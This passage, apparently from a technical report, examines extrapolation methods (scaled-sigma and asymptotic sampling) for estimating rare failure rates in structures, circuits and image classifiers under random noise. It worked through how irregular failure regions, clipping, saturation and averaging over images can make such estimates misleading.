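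Ten failures leave a relative standard error of about 32%, and the five earlier attempts use 50,000 samples that contribute almost nothing to the fit. Starting at a higher noise level avoids most of this waste. In Bayrak's tests on mechanical parts such as a cantilever beam, a clutch and a roof truss, with reliability indices from about 4 to 6, the best starting level was around s = 2.5, and it was further from nominal when failures were rarer. Four levels usually gave the best balance of accuracy and computation, but five were better for the most reliable parts.

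Gasser instead recommends at least three levels for a curve with three coefficients, spaced so that 1/s falls by 0.10 or 0.15 from one level to the next. One of the thesis's examples uses s = 2, 2.9 and 5. If more than half the samples at a level are failures, which makes the reliability index negative, Gasser advises adding any further levels between the existing ones rather than at larger noise. Gasser calls these loose suggestions, since the best number and placement of levels varied from problem to problem in extensive testing, with no clear general rule.

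*Applications of Asymptotic Sampling on High Dimensional Structural Dynamic Problems* (2011) also found that the placement of the levels considerably affects the scatter of the estimate, and proposed a simple algorithm that places them to minimise it. The table above suggests caution about minimising scatter alone, because going from levels 2, 3 and 4 to levels 2, 4 and 8 greatly reduces the scatter but doubles the underestimate. An algorithm that minimises only scatter would make that change whatever the shape of the failure region.

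For a curve with three coefficients and a fixed total number of samples, some set of three noise levels always gives a sampling error at least as low as any larger set. A fourth level is useful mainly for checking the curve against a measurement it does not have to pass through.

Some of the engineering studies also reduce sampling error by replacing independent random draws with sequences of points that fill the space more evenly, such as Sobol sequences. This works well when there are few random variables. In one of Gasser's examples, with a single variable and between 200 and 500 samples per level, the measured indices varied much less across twenty repetitions than those from random draws. The advantage disappears in high dimensions. Gasser quotes a rule that the number of samples has to exceed about eⁿ for n variables that matter equally and interact strongly, which is about 160,000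 samples for twelve variables. Noise on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, so these sequences could help there only if a few directions determined most of the failures and the analyst knew which ones.

### A narrower interval from a stronger assumption

The most effective way to shrink the interval is to use a curve with fewer coefficients. Asymptotic sampling has two, A and B, so two levels are enough. With s = 2 and s = 3, solving for the coefficients and setting s = 1 gives

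r̂(1) = 3.2 r̂(2) − 1.8 r̂(3).

For the half-space at d = 5, the exact indices at these levels are 2.5 and 1.667, and the formula gives the exact value, 8 − 3 = 5. With 10,000 samples at each level, the standard errors of the two measured indices are 0.045 and 0.021. After applying the multipliers, the standard error of r̂(1) is 0.149, so the 95% interval for the index runs from 4.71 to 5.29. The corresponding failure probabilities range from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of between 4 and 5 each way. This interval is far narrower than that of the three-coefficient fit, which left a factor of 21 despite using 30,000 samples rather than 20,000.

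The improvement comes almost entirely from fixing the exponent k, which asymptotic sampling sets to 1. Fixing k = 1 in the scaled-sigma formula has nearly the same effect. The same 20,000 samples then give an interval of a factor of 5.2 each way, although the estimate from exact rates rises to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 58% too high. (The reliability index avoids this bias because it is exact for a half-space at every noise level.)

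With levels at s = 2 and 3, raising the assumed exponent k by 1 while keeping the measured rates the same multiplies the scaled-sigma estimate by 4.5. Being wrong about the exponent by 1 therefore shifts the estimate by about as much as the whole sampling error in one direction, and the interval does not account for this error. In tests by Qin and colleagues, asymptotic sampling gave a fiftieth of the true value for the three-condition corner, whose exponent is 3, with almost no sampling error.

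The interval from three coefficients is wider because it allows for uncertainty about k, within the limits of the formula, while the interval from two coefficients treats k as known. The narrower interval's extra precision is justified only if the analyst has good reason to believe that the nearest failure is an isolated point on a smooth boundary.

Adding a coefficient to the reliability index moves in the opposite direction. Gasser replaces the square in Bucher's line with an adjustable power, giving

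s·r(s) = A + Bs^C,

and argues that this makes the method suitable for a broader range of problems. The limit at small noise stays correct as long as C is positive. But when the boundary is flat, B is zero, and the measurements then contain no information about C. The fit may settle on almost any power, depending on the random errors, and these powers give different extrapolations. Gasser leaves the best way to determine C to future research.

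### Averaging several curves

When the right curve is in doubt, another option is to fit several and average the results. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *A mean extrapolation technique for high reliability analysis*, proposed this for asymptotic sampling, with two families of curves. Bayrak gives the formulas, which in the present notation are

r(s) = A/s + B s^q and r(s) = A/s + B exp(−s^(−q)),

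with q equal to 3, 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/3 in each family. Bucher's curve is the member of the first family with q = 1. The analyst fits A and B separately for each of the ten curves, sets s = 1 in all of them and takes the mean of the ten indices.

Tang and colleagues found that no single curve was preferable across their examples, while the mean was always stable and very close to the exact result. They needed tens of thousands of samples for reasonable accuracy, even with a technique for reusing samples to reduce the cost. (If samples are shared between levels, their errors are no longer independent, and the resampling in step 5 has to keep the shared samples together.)

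A later version from the same group keeps only the six curves with q equal to 2, 1 and 1/2. Bayrak found the mean of these six slightly more accurate than the earlier version. Bayrak also tried replacing the formulas with general-purpose regression methods, including Gaussian processes and support vector regression. These did worse, probably because the formulas have the correct small-noise limit built in, whereas general-purpose methods have no such constraint on how the curve continues beyond the last measurement.

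Averaging protects against choosing the worst curve, but Bayrak points out that the average may not be more accurate than the best curve alone. The thesis therefore weights the curves unequally to minimise the variance of the final index under resampling. One version requires every weight to be between 0 and 1, and the other requires only that the weights add up to 1, so some can be negative. On the test problems, the weighted average was more accurate than the plain mean, and allowing negative weights usually improved accuracy further.

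The weighted average did well on Bayrak's mechanical parts, but a curve's low variance is not in itself a reason to believe its extrapolation. In the half-space example, with 10,000 samples at each of s = 2 and s = 3, the standard error of r̂(1) is 0.11 for q = 3, 0.15 for q = 1 and 0.17 for q = 1/3. Minimising the variance therefore favours q = 3, and would do so whether or not the true index followed that curve. The differences in variance come mostly from how each formula passes on sampling errors, and resampling cannot detect an error in the formula itself.

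All ten curves also share the term A/s and differ only in the correction to it. If the measurements come from noise too large for this form to apply, the ten curves can agree closely and all be wrong. Close agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from ten independent methods, though a wide spread is still a useful warning.

### Tests on circuits

Sun and colleagues tested scaled-sigma sampling on several nanoscale circuits. They report that it was more accurate than traditional importance sampling for circuits with more than a few hundred random variables. Importance sampling draws samples from a different distribution and reweights them.

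The reliability of the method's intervals needs a separate check from its accuracy. An analyst can repeat the whole calculation many times on a system with a known failure rate and count how many of the intervals contain that rate. About one 95% interval in twenty should miss it. But a biased curve can also produce about this miss rate if the intervals are wide. In the half-space example with levels 2, 3 and 4, the 20% underestimate would reduce the intervals' coverage only from 95% to 94.8%, a drop too small to detect with thousands of repetitions.

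### Tests on vibrating structures

The structural tests mostly report single estimates without intervals. In Bucher's earthquake simulation, the estimates from 200 or more samples came within 0.05 of the directly sampled index of 3.75. That index corresponds to about 88 failures in the million direct runs, so its 95% interval is about 3.70 to 3.80. The extrapolated estimates therefore match the direct one to within its sampling error, and the comparison can't measure their accuracy more finely than that.

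Some of this agreement may be luck. In Bucher's flat-boundary test, repeated estimates from 1,000 samples had a standard deviation of more than 0.2, though failures were much rarer there. Without repetitions of the earthquake simulation, we can't tell how often a few hundred samples would come within 0.05 of the right index.

Gasser tested the curve with an adjustable power on two simpler oscillators under random forces. For one whose spring yields under load, 2,160 runs at three noise levels were used to estimate failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁷ for different displacement limits. The reference was direct sampling with 100,000 runs, which produces only ten failures at a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the estimates from there down to 10⁻⁷ had no real check. A ten-storey building model with 4,000 random variables is a stronger test because its reference used 74.7 million runs. Gasser reports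 very good agreement from 2,800 runs, using an extended method that extrapolates in the displacement limit as well as the noise.

In one test, Bucher applied extrapolation to an oscillator whose spring stiffens as it stretches, with 1,500 random variables for the applied force and five noise levels from s = 1 to s = 2. For moderate displacement limits, extrapolation from 5,000 runs matched direct sampling well. At a limit of 0.05 metres, it gave a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ found with about ten million direct runs.

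The two values differ by about 0.14 on the index scale, which is less than one standard deviation in the flat-boundary test. Sampling error could therefore explain the gap. Bucher interprets the gap as a bias that appears at high limits, and suspects that the failure region has several separate parts, in which case the small-noise behaviour behind the method does not help.

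## Irregular failure regions and why a good fit can mislead

Bucher suspected that the oscillator's failure region had several separate parts. Such a region is irregular, meaning that the failures common at larger noise are a poor guide to those at nominal noise. Strong curvature, small enclosed pockets and narrow corridors can have the same effect. Some of these shapes cause errors of a few per cent, while others make the estimate wrong by orders of magnitude even though the curve fits every measurement.

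### Several regions

Two failure regions at about the same distance from the clean input cause little error. *Rare event estimation with sequential directional importance sampling (SDIS)* (Cheng, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) tests a sampling method on two half-spaces on opposite sides of the clean input, both at distance 4. The true P(1) is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Asymptotic sampling applied to the exact failure rates at s = 2 and s = 3 would give 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25% too high. When Qin and colleagues tested asymptotic sampling on two boundaries at distances 5 and 5.5, its estimate was 17% too low.

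The error can be far larger when there is one near region and many distant ones. Suppose a network has one half-space of failures at distance 5 and 1,000 more at distance 7, all in perpendicular directions. At nominal noise, the near half-space causes more than 99% of the failures, and P(1) is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. At s = 2, about 21% of draws fail, almost all of them in the distant regions. Asymptotic sampling from the exact rates at s = 1.5 and s = 2 gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 1,700 times too low. The estimate is too low because the failure rate in the distant regions falls more steeply as the noise shrinks, and the fitted curve continues that steep fall down to s = 1.

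A third measurement, at s = 1.75, would reveal this particular error. The fitted line predicts that s·r(s) is 3.06 there, but the true value is 3.21. With 100,000 samples per level, the difference would be well outside the sampling error.

Larger noise also helps here because it reaches failure regions that a search near the clean input could miss. Cheng and colleagues start their method at three times the nominal noise for this reason. In an example with four boundaries around the input and a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, they needed 517 draws at that level to find 100 failures.

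An analyst still has no simple way to confirm that all failure regions have been found. Chiron (2023) writes in *Estimation de probabilité de défaillance et de sa sensibilité locale* that the number of failure regions is particularly difficult to identify when a system has many inputs and the analyst can observe only its output. In *REscope*, Wu, Xu and colleagues write that existing methods for circuits could not handle several disjoint failure regions.

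### Strong curvature

The effect of curvature depends on which way the boundary bends. If the failure region surrounds the input, asymptotic sampling tends to overestimate the failure probability, as it did for the circle that Qin and colleagues tested. In high dimensions, such a region also makes most noise levels useless. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the network fails whenever the perturbation is longer than 60. Practically every draw at s = 2 fails, so the result contains no information about P(1). Levels of s = 1.05 and s = 1.08 work much better. Using the exact failure rates at those two levels, asymptotic sampling estimates P(1) as about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly twice the true value.

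If the region narrows to a sharp corner, the estimate is too low. A smooth but strongly curved tip can make it too high, as the parabola did when Qin and colleagues fitted their simple formula at large noise. An analyst who suspects strong curvature therefore can't correct for it without knowing the shape.

### Small pockets

A pocket is a failure region with an outer edge as well as an inner one, so a perturbation can be too large to land in it. Qin and colleagues tested a square pocket made by cutting off the outer part of a two-condition corner. The cut hardly changes the failure probability at nominal noise, because almost all the failures there lie close to the corner's tip. But it removes failures at larger noise, so the failure rate falls less steeply towards s = 1. Asymptotic sampling estimated 0.55 of the true failure probability for the pocket and 0.37 for the full corner.

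For a very small pocket of volume v at distance d, the failure rate is the probability density there multiplied by the volume:

P(s) ≈ v (2πs²)^(−M/2) exp(−d²/(2s²)).

As the noise grows, this rate rises to a maximum at s = d/√M, then falls because most draws overshoot the pocket. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels has M = 784, so a pocket at distance 28 has its highest failure rate at exactly nominal noise. At s = 1.5, its failure rate is lower by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴³. Measurements at enlarged noise would miss the pocket, and the estimate would be too low by the pocket's contribution.

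However, a single tiny pocket contributes almost nothing to the failure probability. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) explains why with a theorem showing that independent Gaussian vectors in M dimensions have lengths close to √M and lie about √(2M) apart. Two noise vectors for the digit image are typically about 40 units apart, so even a million of them leave nearly all the space empty. Pockets matter if they are extremely numerous or have edges in only a few of the 784 directions.

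### A narrow corridor

A corridor is bounded in some directions and unbounded in another. The following example has two failure regions. Region A is a half-space at distance 6. Region B is a corridor where one other noise coordinate is above 3 and ten further coordinates are all within 0.5 of zero. The remaining coordinates don't affect whether the network fails, so the image can have any number of pixels. A network might behave like this if a faint pattern in the noise led it to the wrong class and heavier noise destroyed the pattern.

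The coordinates are independent, so the failure rates are simple to calculate:

P_A(s) = Φ(−6/s)

P_B(s) = Φ(−3/s) × [2Φ(0.5/s) − 1]¹⁰.

The term in brackets is the probability that one coordinate stays within 0.5 of zero. It is 0.38 at nominal noise and 0.20 at s = 2. Its tenth power is therefore about 750 times smaller at s = 2, which outweighs the fifty-fold increase in the first factor.

| Noise scale s | Half-space A | Corridor B | Share of failures from B | s·r(s) |
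|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 87 million | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 225,000 | 6.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 950 | 6.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 21% | 5.94 |
| 1 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 5.21 |

Measurements at s = 2 and s = 3 look exactly like those from a half-space. From them, asymptotic sampling gives a reliability index of 6 and a failure probability of 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true probability is 9.25 × 10⁻⁸, more than 90 times higher. Unlike the thousand distant half-spaces, the corridor does not visibly bend the curve, so further measurements at s = 1.5, 2.5 and 4 would all give s·r(s) = 6.00. The corridor becomes the main cause of failure only below s = 1.15, where the total failure rate is less than two in ten million.

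The theory behind the formulas still holds for this region. The nearest failure is in the corridor, at distance 3, and s·r(s) approaches 3 as the noise shrinks. But the noise must be small enough to fit inside the corridor, which means s must be about 0.2 or less. At s = 0.2, the failure rate is around 10⁻⁵¹.

### Noise vectors of different lengths

The corridor is one case of a more general problem, which becomes clearer if we separate the length of a perturbation from its direction. Let q(R) be the share of perturbations of length R that make the network fail, with all directions equally likely. As Cheng and colleagues set out, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is independent of its direction, and the squared length follows a chi-square distribution with M degrees of freedom. If L is the length of a nominal noise vector, noise at scale s has length sL, and the failure rate is the average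 of q over those lengths:

P(s) = E[q(sL)].

In high dimensions, the noise length L hardly varies. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on Bayesian computation, gives a most likely length of √(M − 1) in M dimensions and a standard deviation of about 0.7 for any M. For the 784-pixel digit image, the length is about 28 ± 0.7 for nominal noise and 42 ± 1.1 for noise at s = 1.5. The dividing point at 33.6 is about eight standard deviations from both. Fewer than one nominal draw in 10¹³ is longer than that, and an even smaller fraction of draws at s = 1.5 are shorter.

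Measurements at s = 1.5 and above therefore estimate q(R) for lengths of about 42 and more, while P(1) depends on q(R) near 28. Suppose a network fails on 1% of perturbations shorter than 33 and on none of the longer ones. Then P(1) is 1%, but an experiment at s = 1.5, 2 and 3 would produce no failures. Such a network is very unlikely, but the failure counts cannot rule it out.

Estimating q(28) from q(42) requires assuming a shape for the failure region. For a half-space in many dimensions, q(R) is approximately Φ(−d√M/R), so measuring q(42) determines d, which determines q(28). If the region is not a half-space, this calculation can be wrong however precise the measurement of q(42) is.

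Bringing the noise levels closer to nominal does not solve the problem. Lengths at s = 1.05 still differ from nominal ones by two standard deviations. For a half-space at d = 5, the failure rate at s = 1.05 is only about 3.3 times P(1), so estimating it by counting failures is nearly as impractical as direct sampling.

This also limits what we can learn about images from tests in two or three dimensions. In two dimensions, most nominal draws have lengths between 0 and 3. If the failure region is a half-space at distance 5, the only draws that fail are exceptionally long, with lengths just over 5. Noise at s = 3 often produces such lengths, so it samples the perturbations that cause the nominal failures. In 784 dimensions, the nominal draws that fail have a length of about 28.5, which noise at s = 3 practically never produces. Qin and colleagues used two-dimensional regions for two of their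 tests with known answers, the circle and the square pocket, so the good results for them do not carry over to networks with thousands of inputs.

### Rays that leave the failure region

A weaker assumption than a half-space would still give an upper limit on P(1). Suppose that in every direction from the clean input, once the network starts to fail, it goes on failing at every greater distance. Then q(R) never decreases as R grows, and P(1) can't exceed the failure rate measured at any larger noise level, apart from sampling error. This limit is usually too loose to be useful, because failure rates rise so steeply with the noise.

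Corridors and pockets violate even this assumption, because a ray can enter them and leave again. *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2024) reports how this affects a method proposed by Cheng and colleagues. The method finds failures at enlarged noise, locates the distance at which failure begins in the direction of each one, and calculates the chance that less noisy draws go beyond that distance. The standard version looks for only one boundary crossing per direction.

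In a two-dimensional example with several failure regions, the standard version gave an average estimate of 5.09 × 10⁻⁶, while direct sampling with 10⁸ draws gave 3.71 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate was too low by a factor of about seven, but repeated runs varied by only 12%, so an analyst who judged the method by how well its runs agreed would have thought it very reliable.

### Why the interval does not widen

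The same thing happens to the confidence interval in the corridor example. With asymptotic sampling at s = 2 and s = 3, resampling the failure counts typically gives these intervals:

| Samples per level | Expected failures from the corridor | 95% interval for P(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00006 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

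All three intervals exclude the true value, 9.25 × 10⁻⁸, and more samples only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. With very few samples, the interval could be wide enough to include the true value, but only because of sampling error, since the procedure doesn't account for the corridor.

A better way of calculating the interval would not help either. Even with a million samples at each level, more than 99% of experiments contain no failure from the corridor. Their counts are the same as those from a network with the half-space alone, whose failure probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so any procedure that uses only the counts must give both networks the same interval. An interval narrow enough to be informative about the network with the half-space alone will almost always be wrong about the network that also has the corridor.

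Agreement between different curves doesn't show that the estimate is right either. Tang and colleagues' averaging method uses ten curves, and for the failure rates at s = 2 and s = 3, all ten reduce to A/s and give an index of 6.

A straight line on a plot does not guarantee an accurate extrapolation either. Qin and colleagues demonstrated this for extrapolation that relaxes the definition of failure instead of enlarging the noise. Their example fails when R is less than S, where S is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and R between 0.999 and 1.999. The failure probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The measured points lay close to a straight line on the plot that the method's developers use, but the extrapolated probability was 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or 271 times too high. Qin and colleagues attribute the error to applying a formula designed for variables with normal tails to uniform variables, which have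 no tails.

Other methods that approach rare failures through easier ones face a similar difficulty. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) argues that subset simulation depends on assumptions about the failure region that are not immediately obvious, and that engineers need ways to check them.

### Two estimates of a very rare accident

The corridor is an invented example, but large unexplained errors may also occur in realistic models. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents in Complex Systems*, Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018) simulated an airliner descending between two mountain peaks with a faulty altimeter. The random inputs were the altitude error, the time the pilot takes to notice it, and two wind components.

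In still air, the aircraft hits the ground only if it flies at least about 1,400 feet too low and the pilot takes at least about 200 seconds to react. Both conditions are unlikely. The altitude error has a standard deviation of 100 feet, so 1,400 feet is fourteen standard deviations from the mean, and the average reaction time is 30 seconds.

Romani de Oliveira and Musiak applied asymptotic sampling to the model with all four random inputs, using about 254,000 simulated flights. It gave a reliability index of 13.4, which corresponds to a failure probability of around 10⁻⁴¹. They compared this with their own method, which uses a search algorithm called DIRECT to divide the input space into boxes, with smaller boxes near the failures. The method then adds up the probabilities of the boxes that lead to a collision. With about the same number of flights, their method gave a probability of around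 10⁻²¹, or an index of about 9.5.

The two estimates differ by twenty orders of magnitude, and Romani de Oliveira and Musiak write that they do not understand why. They added a measurement at s = 2.5, which took several hours and did not change the result significantly. They prefer their own estimate because it is more cautious for a risk assessment, but a more cautious estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

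Direct sampling could not show which estimate was right, because even the higher one implies only about one collision per 10²¹ flights. Asymptotic sampling underestimated the failure probability for the corners that Qin and colleagues tested, so the shape of the failure region may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. The study doesn't test this explanation, and its other estimate could also be wrong.

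Romani de Oliveira and Musiak did not attempt the same comparison on a version of the model with turbulence, in which thousands of small, successive random gusts act on an aircraft whose controls respond to its own motion. They warn that enlarging the gusts can easily make this feedback loop unstable, so most of the simulated crashes would follow a loss of control. Their study was about aircraft that fly into the ground while still under control, so a curve fitted to the enlarged gusts would mostly describe a different kind of accident. They considered detecting and discarding the unstable flights, but expected this to be quite difficult.

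## Applying the method to trained networks

An image classifier is in some ways easier to study than an aircraft in turbulence. It has no feedback loop that large noise could destabilise, a run takes a fraction of a second, and the analyst knows the noise distribution exactly because they generate the noise. But pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so very strong noise is clipped before it reaches the network. Heavy noise can also hide the image completely. People usually want one failure rate for a whole test set, but the average over many images follows a different curve from the failure rate of a single image.

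A brief literature search in October 2026 found no published test of scaled-sigma or asymptotic sampling on a trained network. The case for using either method on trained networks relies on indirect evidence, mainly measurements of how networks respond to noise and where their failures lie.

### Clipping

Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Gaussian noise pushes some pixels outside this range, and image software usually moves them back to the nearest limit, which is called clipping. As a result, the perturbation that reaches the network grows more slowly than the noise. The table gives the root-mean-square change in one pixel for σ₀ = 0.1:

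| Noise scale s | Without clipping | Mid-grey pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.275 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.326 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.359 | 0.339 |

A mid-grey pixel can change by at most 0.5, so quadrupling the noise multiplies its perturbation by only about 3.3. A black pixel can't get darker, so it loses half of its mean squared change at every noise level, but its perturbation stays almost proportional to s until the noise is strong enough to push it to white.

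Gao and Boning say scaled-sigma sampling is designed for Gaussian or truncated Gaussian variation, and clipped noise is neither. The theory still applies if we treat clipping as the first step of the network, because the noise before clipping is Gaussian and the set of unclipped noise vectors that cause a failure is the same at every s. But a failure boundary that is flat in the network's input space becomes curved in the space of unclipped noise.

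For a mid-grey image and a flat boundary at d = 5 that depends about equally on many pixels, clipping has almost no effect at nominal noise, so P(1) is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, as before. But at s = 2, 3 and 4, s·r(s) is 5.06, 5.46 and 6.14, instead of the 5 it would be without clipping. On a plot of s·r(s) against s², clipping therefore produces a curve that is level near s = 1 and then climbs.

Asymptotic sampling gives an estimate 2.6 times too high from s = 2 and s = 3, and five times too high from s = 3 and s = 4. From s = 1.5 and s = 2, the error is only 19%. The scaled-sigma formula fitted at s = 2, 3 and 4 comes within about 10% of the true value, but only because the effect of clipping offsets the formula's usual underestimate.

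The analyst can check each noise level by measuring the root-mean-square perturbation after clipping and dividing it by s. If the result is more than a per cent or two below its value at nominal noise, the analyst should discard that level. In the example, the analyst would keep s = 2 and discard s = 3.

The rule doesn't cover every effect of clipping. Black pixels also get brighter on average, by about 0.4σ, because clipping removes the negative half of the noise. For a black 28 × 28 image at σ = 0.1, this adds about 0.04 to every pixel and shifts the image by a distance of about 1.1. The boundary in the example is only 0.5 away in the same units, so a network that is sensitive to background brightness could fail mainly because of the shift. The shift grows in proportion to s, which adds a term proportional to s to s·r(s), and neither fitting formula includes such a term.

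Other processing between the noise and the network can matter even more. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier, trained on noisy images, under the strongest Gaussian noise in a standard set of corruptions. It labelled 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published noisy images, which had been JPEG-compressed. To estimate the failure rate of a network in a deployed camera, an analyst therefore has to add the noise at the point where it arises and keep every later step the same at all noise levels.

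### When noise hides the image

When the noise is much stronger than the image, the network's answer depends mostly on the noise. If a ten-class network then spreads its answers evenly over the classes, the failure rate levels off at 90%. If it settles on one class, such as "frog", the failure rate approaches 100% for pictures of anything else. For a picture of a frog, it rises at first and then falls towards zero. This levelling off or falling is called saturation. (A half-space also levels off, but at 50%.)

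On a plot of ln P(s) against ln s, saturation makes the curve flatten or turn down at the right-hand end. On the reliability scale, if the failure rate levels off below 50%, r(s) becomes constant and s·r(s) grows in proportion to s. If it levels off above 50%, both r(s) and s·r(s) become negative.

Including a saturated noise level can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose the half-space at d = 5 describes the network well at s = 2 and s = 3, but at s = 6 the failure rate has fallen back to 5% instead of the 20% the half-space predicts. Fitting the scaled-sigma formula to these three levels gives P(1) = 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, about 140 times too low. Asymptotic sampling from s = 2 and s = 6 gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times too high. The two methods err in opposite directions here, so a large disagreement between them can indicate that the highest level is unusable.

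The analyst should discard any level whose failure rate is not clearly higher than the rate at the next lower level. But saturation can begin earlier, while the failure rate is still rising. Adding the same noise to a plain grey image is one way to detect it. If the network's predictions are spread over the classes much as they are for the real image, the noise has hidden the image and the level is not useful. Recording which wrong class the network predicts also helps, because a change in the most common wrong class between levels suggests that the cause of failure has changed. The analyst should choose which levels to keep before calculating P(1), to avoid picking those that give the answer they want. A curve that passes all these checks can still be wrong at nominal noise, as the corridor example showed.

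*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) provides some evidence of levelling off. They trained small networks on five data sets: cancer deaths, flu vaccination rates, heart disease, breast cancer and MNIST (handwritten digits). They raised the noise from zero to one standard deviation of each input feature, in steps of 0.01. Their curves show relative error rather than failure rates. Each one gives a level that exceeds the network's average squared error 95% of the time, divided by the network's error without noise. For the classification tasks, the error is the Brier score, which compares the predicted class probabilities with the right answer.

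All the curves fitted an S-shaped formula called the Gompertz function,

f(x) = D + (U − D) exp(−exp(−b(x − m))),

where x is the noise level, D and U are the lower and upper limits, b sets the steepness and m is the point of fastest growth. The fits explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. Levene and Harris describe a flat start, a steep middle and a saturated end, where the network's predictions have lost their value.

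For MNIST, the fitted curve levels off at a Brier score of about 0.43, which is 31 times the noise-free score. A network that always predicted the same digit with full confidence would score 0.9 on a balanced set. The plateau is therefore evidence of saturation, but it doesn't show that the predictions settled on one class.

The same fit also shows that a curve can match well overall and still be inaccurate at low noise. The fitted MNIST curve equals 0.63 at zero noise, where the true value is 1 by definition. It still explains 99.9% of the variation because the large values at high noise dominate that percentage. The Gompertz function would be a poor choice for extrapolating failure rates anyway, because it stays above its lower limit even at zero noise, whereas the failure rate of a correctly labelled image has to fall to zero.

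### One image and the average over many

Robustness benchmarks usually report an average over a test set. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this average as the expected value of the result for one input. The average does not have to follow the half-space law, even if every image in the set does.

Let g(x) be the density of boundary distances among correctly labelled images, so that a share g(x)dx of them have a boundary distance between x and x + dx. If each image follows the half-space law, the average failure rate is

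A(s) = ∫ g(x) Φ(−x/s) dx,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Substituting x = su gives

A(s) = s ∫ g(su) Φ(−u) du.

The function Φ(−u) is negligible once u exceeds about 3. If g hardly changes between zero and 3s, we can replace g(su) by g(0). The remaining integral of Φ(−u) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, and so

A(s) ≈ 0.4 g(0) s.

The average is proportional to the noise level, although each individual rate falls off far more steeply as the noise shrinks.

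Suppose the distances are spread uniformly from 0 to 20, so g(0) is 0.05. The average failure rate is then 2% at s = 1, 4% at s = 2 and 6% at s = 3. An image at d = 10 has a failure rate of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ at s = 1 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ at s = 2. Doubling the noise from s = 1 to s = 2 doubles the average failure rate but multiplies the failure rate of this image by about 4 × 10¹⁶.

The average comes almost entirely from images near the boundary. At nominal noise, the 5% of images with distances below 1 contribute 79% of it, and the 10% with distances below 2 contribute 98%. The average therefore carries almost no information about the other 90%.

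Applying asymptotic sampling to the averages at s = 2 and s = 3 gives 0.25% at nominal noise, one-eighth of the true 2%. The scaled-sigma formula fits the averages exactly, with k = 1 and c = 0. The fitted value of c is correct because √(2c) is the distance to the nearest failure, and some images in the set are arbitrarily close to the boundary. Extrapolation is unnecessary here, however, because running the network on one noisy copy of each of 10,000 images would produce about 200 failures, enough to measure the 2% average with a relative standard error of 7%.

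The average becomes hard to measure only if the set contains no images near the boundary, perhaps because the system declines to answer when its two best classes have similar scores. Suppose the distances are uniform from 5 to 20. The average is then 0.40% at s = 3, 0.027% at s = 2 and only 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ at s = 1. For small s, it is approximately

A(s) ≈ g(5) s³ φ(5/s) / 25,

where φ is the standard normal density. The exponent k is therefore 3, although it is 1 for every image in the set. From the averages at s = 2 and s = 3, asymptotic sampling gives an estimate 24 times too low.

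If the average failure rate at nominal noise is large enough to measure, direct sampling is the right way to estimate it. Extrapolation should be done image by image when the question concerns particular images, or when failures across the whole set are too rare to count.

Extrapolating for every image is feasible for a small network. At 30,000 runs per image, a set of 10,000 images needs 3 × 10⁸ runs. These would take about 54 hours at the reference speed Wang and colleagues used in their digit experiment, compared with the twenty years calculated earlier for direct sampling.

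However, averaging the extrapolated estimates across images also biases the result upward. If an estimate's error is normal on the logarithmic scale, the estimate is too high on average, because overestimating by a given factor adds more than underestimating by the same factor subtracts. In the earlier half-space example, with levels at s = 2, 3 and 4 and 10,000 samples at each, the standard error of ln P̂(1) was 1.56. With that standard error, the mean of many such estimates is about exp(1.56²/2), or 3.4, times the true mean. Using more samples per image reduces this bias, but using more images does not.

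### Averages on a benchmark

The linear law depends on how many images lie close to the boundary, so it needs checking against real networks. PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares 229 trained models, and for some of them it gives average results at four strengths of Gaussian noise. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained in three ways, the failure rates are:

| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
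|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 38% | 56% | 69% |
| On Gaussian noise | 0.8% | 7.8% | 17% | 30% |
| On adversarial perturbations | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 8.5% |

Quadrupling the noise from 0.03 to 0.12 raises the failure rate 18-fold for ordinary training, 38-fold for training on noise and 16-fold for adversarial training, compared with the fourfold rise expected under the linear law. At the strongest noise setting, the ordinary network's failure rate is also well above the 50% limit for half-spaces, so the half-space law cannot describe all of its images there.

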